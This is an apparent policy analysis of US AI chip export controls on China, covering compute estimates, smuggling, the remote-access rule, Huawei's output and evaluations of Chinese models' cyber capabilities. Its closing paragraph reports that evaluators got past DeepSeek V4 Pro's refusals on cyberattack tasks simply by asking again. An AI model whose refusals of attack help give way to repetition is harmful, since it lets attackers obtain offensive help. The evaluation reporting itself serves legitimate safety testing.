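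The conclusion doesn't follow just from AI leveling off. In world 5, AI has leveled off, but Sullivan and Feldman still consider chip controls valuable because catching up is hard. The Brookings argument therefore also depends on catching up being easy. Its example is GLM-5, a Chinese model that Brookings says matches American ones at coding and relies entirely on Chinese chips. If China can match American models at the frontier using only its own chips, the controls would be nearly useless even in world 3, where superintelligence is coming. So the ease of catching up matters at least as much as the pace of progress.

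Recent benchmark results contradict the claim that AI progress has hit a wall. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, slightly faster than the average since 2024. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, and the best model scored about half a percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard setup.

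Steady improvement on tests doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. But AI can cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent, and Sullivan and Feldman expect misuse in biology, cyberattacks and war to be the main danger if progress levels off.

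They advise governments to prefer policies that can be reversed if the world turns out differently than expected. Neither selling chips nor banning their sale is easy to reverse. The United States can't recall chips it has sold, and it can't make China close a factory built because of a ban. But chips go out of date within a few years, while a chip industry can last for decades. So selling is the worse mistake if dangerous capabilities arrive before about 2030, and driving China to build its own industry is worse if they arrive much later.

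## How much computing power still reaches Chinese developers

Chinese developers can buy foreign chips that Washington allows them to have, buy smuggled ones, rent chips in other countries, or buy chips made in China. Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a total. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every source and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, so a chip half as fast counts as half.

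| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | How ChinaTalk estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' public filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centers, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
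| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Sum of the four |

A second ChinaTalk article under the same title instead estimated how much compute China would need for the AI work it is known to do, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers had not consulted each other, but the second admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The total is probably right to within about a factor of two.

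### Chips that China may buy

The first controls did little to reduce the computing power China could buy. In October 2022, BIS limited chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals. Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them before BIS restricted them a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government restricted them in April 2025. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents in the ledger, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running a finished model. The ledger therefore understates how many users China's chips can serve.

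In January 2026, BIS opened the way for a much stronger chip, the H200. Under the terms in the Federal Register, a seller gets case-by-case review only if it certifies, among other things, that:

- the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second;
- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received;
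- the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that nobody on a restricted list can use the chips remotely.

Some of these conditions are hard to check. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that BIS gave no method for deciding whether a sale to China takes chips from American customers. There is also reportedly a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, according to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

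The January rule's easier terms apply only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data center in Malaysia, BIS still reviews the license application with a presumption of denial. So the rule made it easier for a Chinese company to put these chips in China than in a country where American inspectors might be able to visit them.

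Beijing kept most of the H200s out, and about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong when Nvidia stopped shipping them. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them would be more compute than China had legally bought in all previous years. For Nvidia to have stayed under the 50 percent cap, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s. The figure of 600,000 may be too high. At an assumed $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would have cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales of its Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October.

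US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so American officials have already allowed the export of these chips. Beijing could make them available to Chinese developers fairly quickly if it changed its policy.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, so every estimate starts from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) collected reports of tens to hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

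The most thorough later estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, thinks smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made two estimates and combined them:

- For the first, it added up allegations about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it on the assumption that outsiders detect about a quarter of smuggling. This gave 530,000.
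- For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by how many chips each one sells, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave 700,000.

Epoch's estimate of 660,000 and ChinaTalk's of 452,000 each fall within the other's range, and the CNAS figure falls within Epoch's separate range for 2024 of 66,000 to 440,000 chips. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used CNAS's estimates of the number of dealers and their sales. Epoch also partly guessed its detection rate from the rates for other crimes. Investigators are thought to detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud.

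Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the compute on Epoch's list of allegations, and no court had settled either when Epoch published. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The indictment says that most of the servers went on to China, but it gives a value, $510 million, only for those that arrived in April and May 2025.

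The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch used, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's own count found about 86,000 in Megaspeed's servers. The other 50,000 or so, mostly of the newer Blackwell generation, are unaccounted for. They may be in China, but the gap doesn't show where they went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them got there. In November 2026, Megaspeed became part of the scandal over which Jensen Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the scandal involved an alleged Chinese spy linked to the company, and that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. The allegation, even if true, doesn't show where the chips are.

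The established cases are much smaller. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry, and a military laboratory may be able to do useful work with a few dozen good chips.

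Trade statistics provide some evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on prosecutors or journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is large and in the direction one would expect from smuggling, although two countries' customs records often disagree for innocent reasons.

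Huang has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, directly contradicted him. The evidence supports Kessler, but it is much stronger for the existence of a large trade in diverted chips than for a total of hundreds of thousands.

### Rented chips

Chips that Chinese developers use remotely are the largest source of the computing power that still reaches them. They are also the hardest to estimate, because cloud companies don't say who their customers are. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They probably rent some chips in the United States too, but Carnegie suspects that they prefer other countries because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the United States.

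Chinese developers seem able to use distant data centers for large-scale training. In a training run, the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the data center, so it doesn't matter much if the engineers are in Beijing and the chips are in Malaysia. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that this would work, because of the delay in sending signals back and forth. By November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* treated rented clusters as some of the most useful compute that China has. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Chinese companies can't legally buy those chips, so they must have rented or smuggled them.

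King puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is roughly everything the world's cloud companies could have rented out after supplying the American frontier developers, so it is the most China could be using rather than a likely figure.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China would have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a total supply of 4.6 million. Rented chips would therefore make up about 22 percent of China's compute. ChinaTalk's November estimate is similar, at about a fifth, but rises to a third, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if one counts only compute that China can use to train its most advanced models.

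ChinaTalk's estimate for April put rentals by Chinese companies at more than a third of all compute. That share has since fallen because the total has grown, while both of ChinaTalk's estimates of the rented amount are a little over a million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress expected rentals to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, presumably without new restrictions, since it was calling for them.

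### The rule on remote access

BIS restricted these rentals on November 19, 2026. A seller now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center gives Chinese companies, or others from arms-embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers access through intermediaries. A data center operator that begins serving such customers after receiving its chips needs a license at that point, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

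The threshold is easiest to understand in H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 758 H100s

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose that the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed:

- 758 chips × 989.5 trillion operations a second × 0.4 = about 3 × 10^17 operations a second
- 2 × 10^25 / (3 × 10^17) = about 67 million seconds, or a little over two years

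A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on the chips a buyer could get within the limit. Newer chips wouldn't change this much, because the limit is set in total processing performance (TPP), and about 330 of Nvidia's B200s would reach it. A Chinese company therefore can't train a very large model within the limit, although better methods mean that training a model as good as GPT-4 takes much less computing power than it did in 2023.

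Operators can't avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A company could still rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites. These would be poor for training one big model but would work quite well for answering customers' questions, since each site could run its own copy of a model. The rule should therefore reduce China's ability to train large models more than its ability to run them.

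The exception for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos a user sees, could be a larger gap. The Vanguard USA notes that the license requirement doesn't apply to them. ByteDance, which built TikTok, has an obvious commercial need for such systems. If it could rent a large cluster for recommendations and then use it to train a language model, the exception would undo much of the rule. To catch that, someone would have to check what the chips are used for as well as who is paying for them.

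ChinaTalk also reads the rule as excluding data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It expects BIS to clarify this. American officials could at least more easily monitor such a customer and cut it off.

BIS also restricted chip shipments to places from which they might be diverted. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless they involve only preapproved companies.

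Data centers that already gave Chinese companies more computing power than permitted have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Since they have their chips in place, the strength of this threat depends on how much they need new ones. As long as AI keeps improving and chips are scarce, a cloud company that can't buy the next generation will soon lose customers. But it could instead keep its Chinese customers on the old chips for a few years and buy nothing more from America.

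### Who will enforce the controls

The November rule relies heavily on companies checking one another. A seller has to keep records of how a data center screens its customers and who ultimately owns them. If the data center won't say, the seller has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Officials can review these records without visiting every data center, but a false record may go unnoticed for a long time. In the Supermicro case, Epoch notes a long gap between BIS holding up shipments to the front company and the public charges.

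BIS expects the rule to bring about 100 more license applications a year. It will decide them case by case, and according to ChinaTalk, it hasn't said what it will consider. A lenient administration could approve most of them without changing the rule.

There is some reason to expect this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department and has to enforce the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. ChinaTalk reports that critics accused Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, of stalling a crackdown on smuggling, and says Trump's support for Huang leaves enforcement "up in the air". But Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip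 imports and power use, which would make large violations harder to hide.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS argues that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it restricted exports to other countries if they were "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. The National Law Review finds this rather surprising, because many companies had understood that they could rent out chips as long as they didn't hand them over. BIS had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed Congress to give it this power. If a court agreed, BIS would have to rely on conditions in its licenses for selling chips, which Carnegie says it could have done all along.

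The Remote Access Security Act was still a proposal when the rule came out. Other bills would go further on chip sales. IFP describes the AI OVERWATCH Act and the earlier GAIN AI Act as bipartisan attempts at an "America First" policy for compute, and says the January rule's condition about American supply reflects the same idea. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

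### Chips that China makes

American decisions about chip sales and rentals would matter much less if China could make enough good chips. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's ledger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia sells, and no more than 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

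Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else at the moment, because Chinese companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only in small quantities. Epoch's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei gets around the shortage:

| Huawei's chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
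| 80,000 | More recently smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch estimates that even smuggling in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced for Huawei in 2028 would raise that year's figure to only about 11 percent.

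The controls on chip-making equipment also hold back the processors. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch doesn't expect it to build its own until after 2030. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while TSMC fits about 224 million. Huawei can partly make up for the lower density by using more silicon in each chip and connecting more chips. Quantity is less of a problem for processors. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to replace the TSMC-made processors that Huawei had stockpiled.

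Past predictions of Chinese output have been too low. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, but Epoch now thinks it made 800,000. Part of the difference is explained by foreign processors and memory that Huawei had stockpiled and can't use again. Still, officials deciding how tight to make the controls would be wise to allow for the possibility that current predictions are also too low.

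So far, Huawei's large projects seem modest compared with American ones. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the United States.

### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

China was trying to make its own chips well before the 2022 rules, and it now wants to replace foreign suppliers at nearly every step, as Chan told a House committee in April 2026. But when Chinese buyers had the choice, most preferred even Nvidia's weakened chips. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Chinese buyers legally received about a million chips from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

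That choice has largely disappeared. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. This is partly due to US bans and partly due to Chinese policy. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes H200 shipments stalled while the Chinese government promoted domestic chips. Huawei says its next training chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

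The controls probably sped up China's chip industry by giving Huawei customers and money that it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. But Huawei still cannot make as many chips as those customers want. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with orders, and the shortages of HBM and advanced equipment are partly the result of American controls.

China still has less compute than it would have had without the controls. A comparison generous to the critics assumes that Huawei would have made no AI chips in 2026 if Nvidia had been free to sell. If Chinese customers had then bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, they would have received 4.6 million H100-equivalents that year, more than five times what Huawei will make. They might have bought less, but the controls would have increased their supply only if they had bought less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

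The comparison could look different in the 2030s. Huawei will spend some of its new revenue on research, and in 2030 it plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips to make up for SMIC's larger transistors. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. The claim that Huawei can't catch up is well supported until about 2030. After that, whether it can depends on Chinese memory and lithography machines that don't exist yet.

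### China's total against America's

The United States has far more compute than China, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Since 2022, about 72 percent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Epoch's customs data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. King puts China's projected ownership in 2026 at less than 5 percent of America's, a ratio of more than twenty to one. The Institute for Progress gives the United States a sixteenfold advantage in compute for training.

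The counts differ partly because they treat rented chips differently. If ByteDance rents an H100 in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the first count assigns the chip to Malaysia and the second assigns it to the United States. For most questions about AI risk, who uses the chip matters more than where it is or who owns it. ChinaTalk's April total, which includes rentals, was about 14 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then.

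China's supply is growing quickly even though its share is small. The total computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so a country with a constant share gets much more each year. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a projection by the market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur that China's computing power for AI would grow by 88 percent in 2026, to 2,576.5 exaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, somewhat fewer than the 3.6 million that remain in the Institute for Progress estimate after subtracting rented chips.

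In January 2025, Amodei argued that the controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. China now has the equivalent of millions of H100s. His argument for an American lead can still hold, because it depends on how much compute China has relative to the United States, and American developers have many times more. China's compute also includes weaker chips, which dozens of companies share and need to serve their existing customers.

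The non-proliferation argument is weaker, because it depends on whether a developer has enough chips to build something dangerous, regardless of how many its competitors have. A Chinese company that gathered 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, about 2 percent of the 4.6 million, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed.

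## How far a shortage of chips holds back dangerous capabilities

A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips builds models that are just as dangerous, but later. The length of the delay depends largely on how fast the computing power needed to train such a model is falling, and so does the number of other people who can build one by then.

### Why cheaper training works in two directions

Training a program to recognize what was in a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) traces such savings to better chips and better algorithms. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for that level of accuracy every nine months between 2012 and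 2022.

As training gets cheaper, more people can afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect), and the same budget pays for a more capable model (the performance effect). Suppose a large company, a smaller company and a hobbyist each have a fixed training budget. As costs fall, the large company is the first to afford a model with some new capability, such as finding flaws in software. The smaller company gets there next and the hobbyist last, but by then the large company has a much better model.

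The example assumes that everyone hears about better methods at the same time and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. In reality, the leading developers increase their budgets faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone leaks or steals them, everyone who gets them catches up with that model at once.

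### How a large gap in chips becomes a lag of months

A simple formula shows roughly how a shortage of chips turns into a delay. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

Here R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms, so a developer that learns to train an equally capable model with half the compute has doubled its effective compute.

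To match the leader's current level, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must wait until its own effective compute has grown tenfold. If compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold each year. The follower then needs ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. With a quarter of the leader's compute, it needs about 6 months.

Barnett cites yearly efficiency gains ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows the lag at both ends of that range, with compute still growing fivefold.

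| Leader's compute divided by follower's | Lag if efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Lag if efficiency improves 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 16 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 10 months |

Even at the lower rate, each doubling of the ratio adds only about three months. A control that halved China's supply would delay its models by about three months, whether China had started with half of America's compute or a fiftieth. Losing all its rented chips, which may be a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, would delay China by a little under two months. ChinaTalk valued remote access at six months of lead in the title of its November article. By the formula, Chinese developers would have to lose three-quarters of their training compute to fall that much further behind. Alibaba and ByteDance might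 lose close to that share without remote access, because they seem to do most of their advanced training abroad.

The formula assumes that both sides' compute grows equally fast, that each side puts the same share of its chips into its biggest training run, that the follower learns every new method as soon as the leader does, and that capability depends only on effective compute. None of these assumptions is quite true. If China's compute grew only threefold a year while America's grew fivefold, a tenfold gap would initially put China nearly 13 months behind, and each further year of American progress would add almost three months to the lag.

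A chip shortage caused by export controls would also delay China longer if AI were advancing slowly. If compute stopped growing and efficiency improved threefold a year, a tenfold gap in compute would put China 25 months behind.

R depends on the quality of the chips that China is allowed to buy as well as their number. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that recent changes to the rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If Chinese and American developers had equal numbers of chips, that would reduce the lag from 14 months to less than 6. But a Chinese developer can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them, and better chips make no difference while Beijing blocks their import.

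### What tests of Chinese models show

The Institute for Progress estimates a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute. With that figure, the formula gives a lag of about a year, or six months if efficiency improves very fast. Most measurements of the lag fall between four and eight months.

Many of these tests compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. They are a reasonable guide to China's lag because many of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (which makes GLM). Epoch AI compared open and closed models on its Capabilities Index in May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists a later comparison of their skill at cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier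 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a DeepSeek model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which, like Epoch AI's index, combines several benchmarks.

| Who measured the lag | Date | Ability | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months |
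| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May and looked for the latest date on which that model would have been about level with the best model in the world. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This is a lenient test, and the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score also has to be higher.

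Epoch thinks even this may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from outside companies hosting the open-weight models badly during private tests. If the true gap were twice the one measured on public benchmarks, Epoch's estimate of four months would become eight, the same as CAISI's.

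CAISI has an interest of its own, since it is part of the Commerce Department, as BIS is, and its parent agency, NIST, gives it a role in advancing American leadership in AI. It also reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the one from Britain's AISI. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the model matched an American model released five months before it. In a longer simulated attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old American model that had not been at the frontier even when it was new. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models of early 2026, which now looks too optimistic.

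For the narrow tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems, from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need ten years' experience. The longer test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks and a little under seven months behind in the simulation. AISI trusts the simulations less because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

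How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 it became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's public coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages and asked it to turn them into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

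On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5, but Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tried seven times would have a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A single success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network had no defenders who might notice the failures. Still, a lag in average performance offers little protection when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

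Nobody can measure the lag for a new capability until the follower catches up. AISI warns that its estimated lag of four to seven months doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models that made unusually large advances in cyberattacks in April 2026. Past lags have varied. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model that reasons at length before answering, but R1 did not fully catch up.

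There is less evidence from the Chinese developers themselves. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu allegedly delayed releases because it was short of chips. Ahmed writes that the Chinese lag may grow to nine months, which he attributes to a crackdown on distillation as well as the export controls. If the report is right, the shortage is slowing at least one leading developer. The report doesn't show whether Zhipu lacked chips to train its models or to serve customers, and a company that lacks only chips to serve customers can publish the weights and let others run the model.

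### Whether the shortage made Chinese developers more efficient

The controls could have increased the danger if they forced Chinese developers to find better methods. DeepSeek publishes much of its research, so a method it invented to save chips would soon help American developers build stronger models and smaller groups build dangerous ones. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, DeepSeek's success suggests that "technological adaptation can counteract compute limitations". The think tank gives no data for this, but Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough test of the claim.

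| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
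| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek raised its score by 13 points in a year with only about a quarter more training compute. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months with about an eleventh of the compute, and scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with perhaps 1/86 of Grok 4's compute.

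Better training methods can't easily explain the whole elevenfold difference. Even if efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, it would have improved only about sevenfold between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 may be wrong. Chinese developers may also have gained from distillation or from tuning their models to public benchmarks. Newer models also often do better because they use more compute to answer each question, which estimates of training compute don't include.

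The figures also don't show that the shortage was the cause. Alibaba's Qwen3 outscored OpenAI's gpt-oss in the same summer with about the same training compute. This fits the idea that Chinese developers use chips more efficiently, but the margins of error overlap. Developers who face no export controls save compute too. Pilz and colleagues note that in 2022 the American company Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, seemingly because it had less money than OpenAI. Even a company with plenty of chips has the incentive Amodei describes, since it can put whatever it saves into a bigger model.

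DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored seven points higher with less than a sixth of the training compute. The difference in compute alone implies an efficiency gain of at least 2.8-fold a year, close to the bottom of Barnett's range. The higher score means the true gain was larger, but that gain doesn't need a special explanation.

A shortage can also slow research, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to find many improvements first, partly because they can hire the best researchers. The controls probably pushed Chinese developers toward economical methods, some of which have spread, but there is no good evidence that this made AI as a whole more efficient than it would otherwise have been. That claim would be more convincing if Chinese efficiency had started improving faster than the American trend after October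 2022, measured on private tests and without distillation.

### What a few months are worth to defenders

Suppose a small terrorist group can spend a thousandth of what the leading developer spends on training a model, and its budget never grows. If chips get cheaper at the historical rate and training efficiency improves threefold a year, the group could train a model as good as today's best in just under five years. If efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, it would need about a year and a half. But if a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally good model in seven months, the group can download them then. The controls can therefore delay misuse by such a group mainly by delaying the company, as long as no other developer publishes an equally good model first.

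After that, neither a lack of chips nor the model's safeguards will hinder the group much. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the American models it tested alongside them. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused to help with the narrow tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again.

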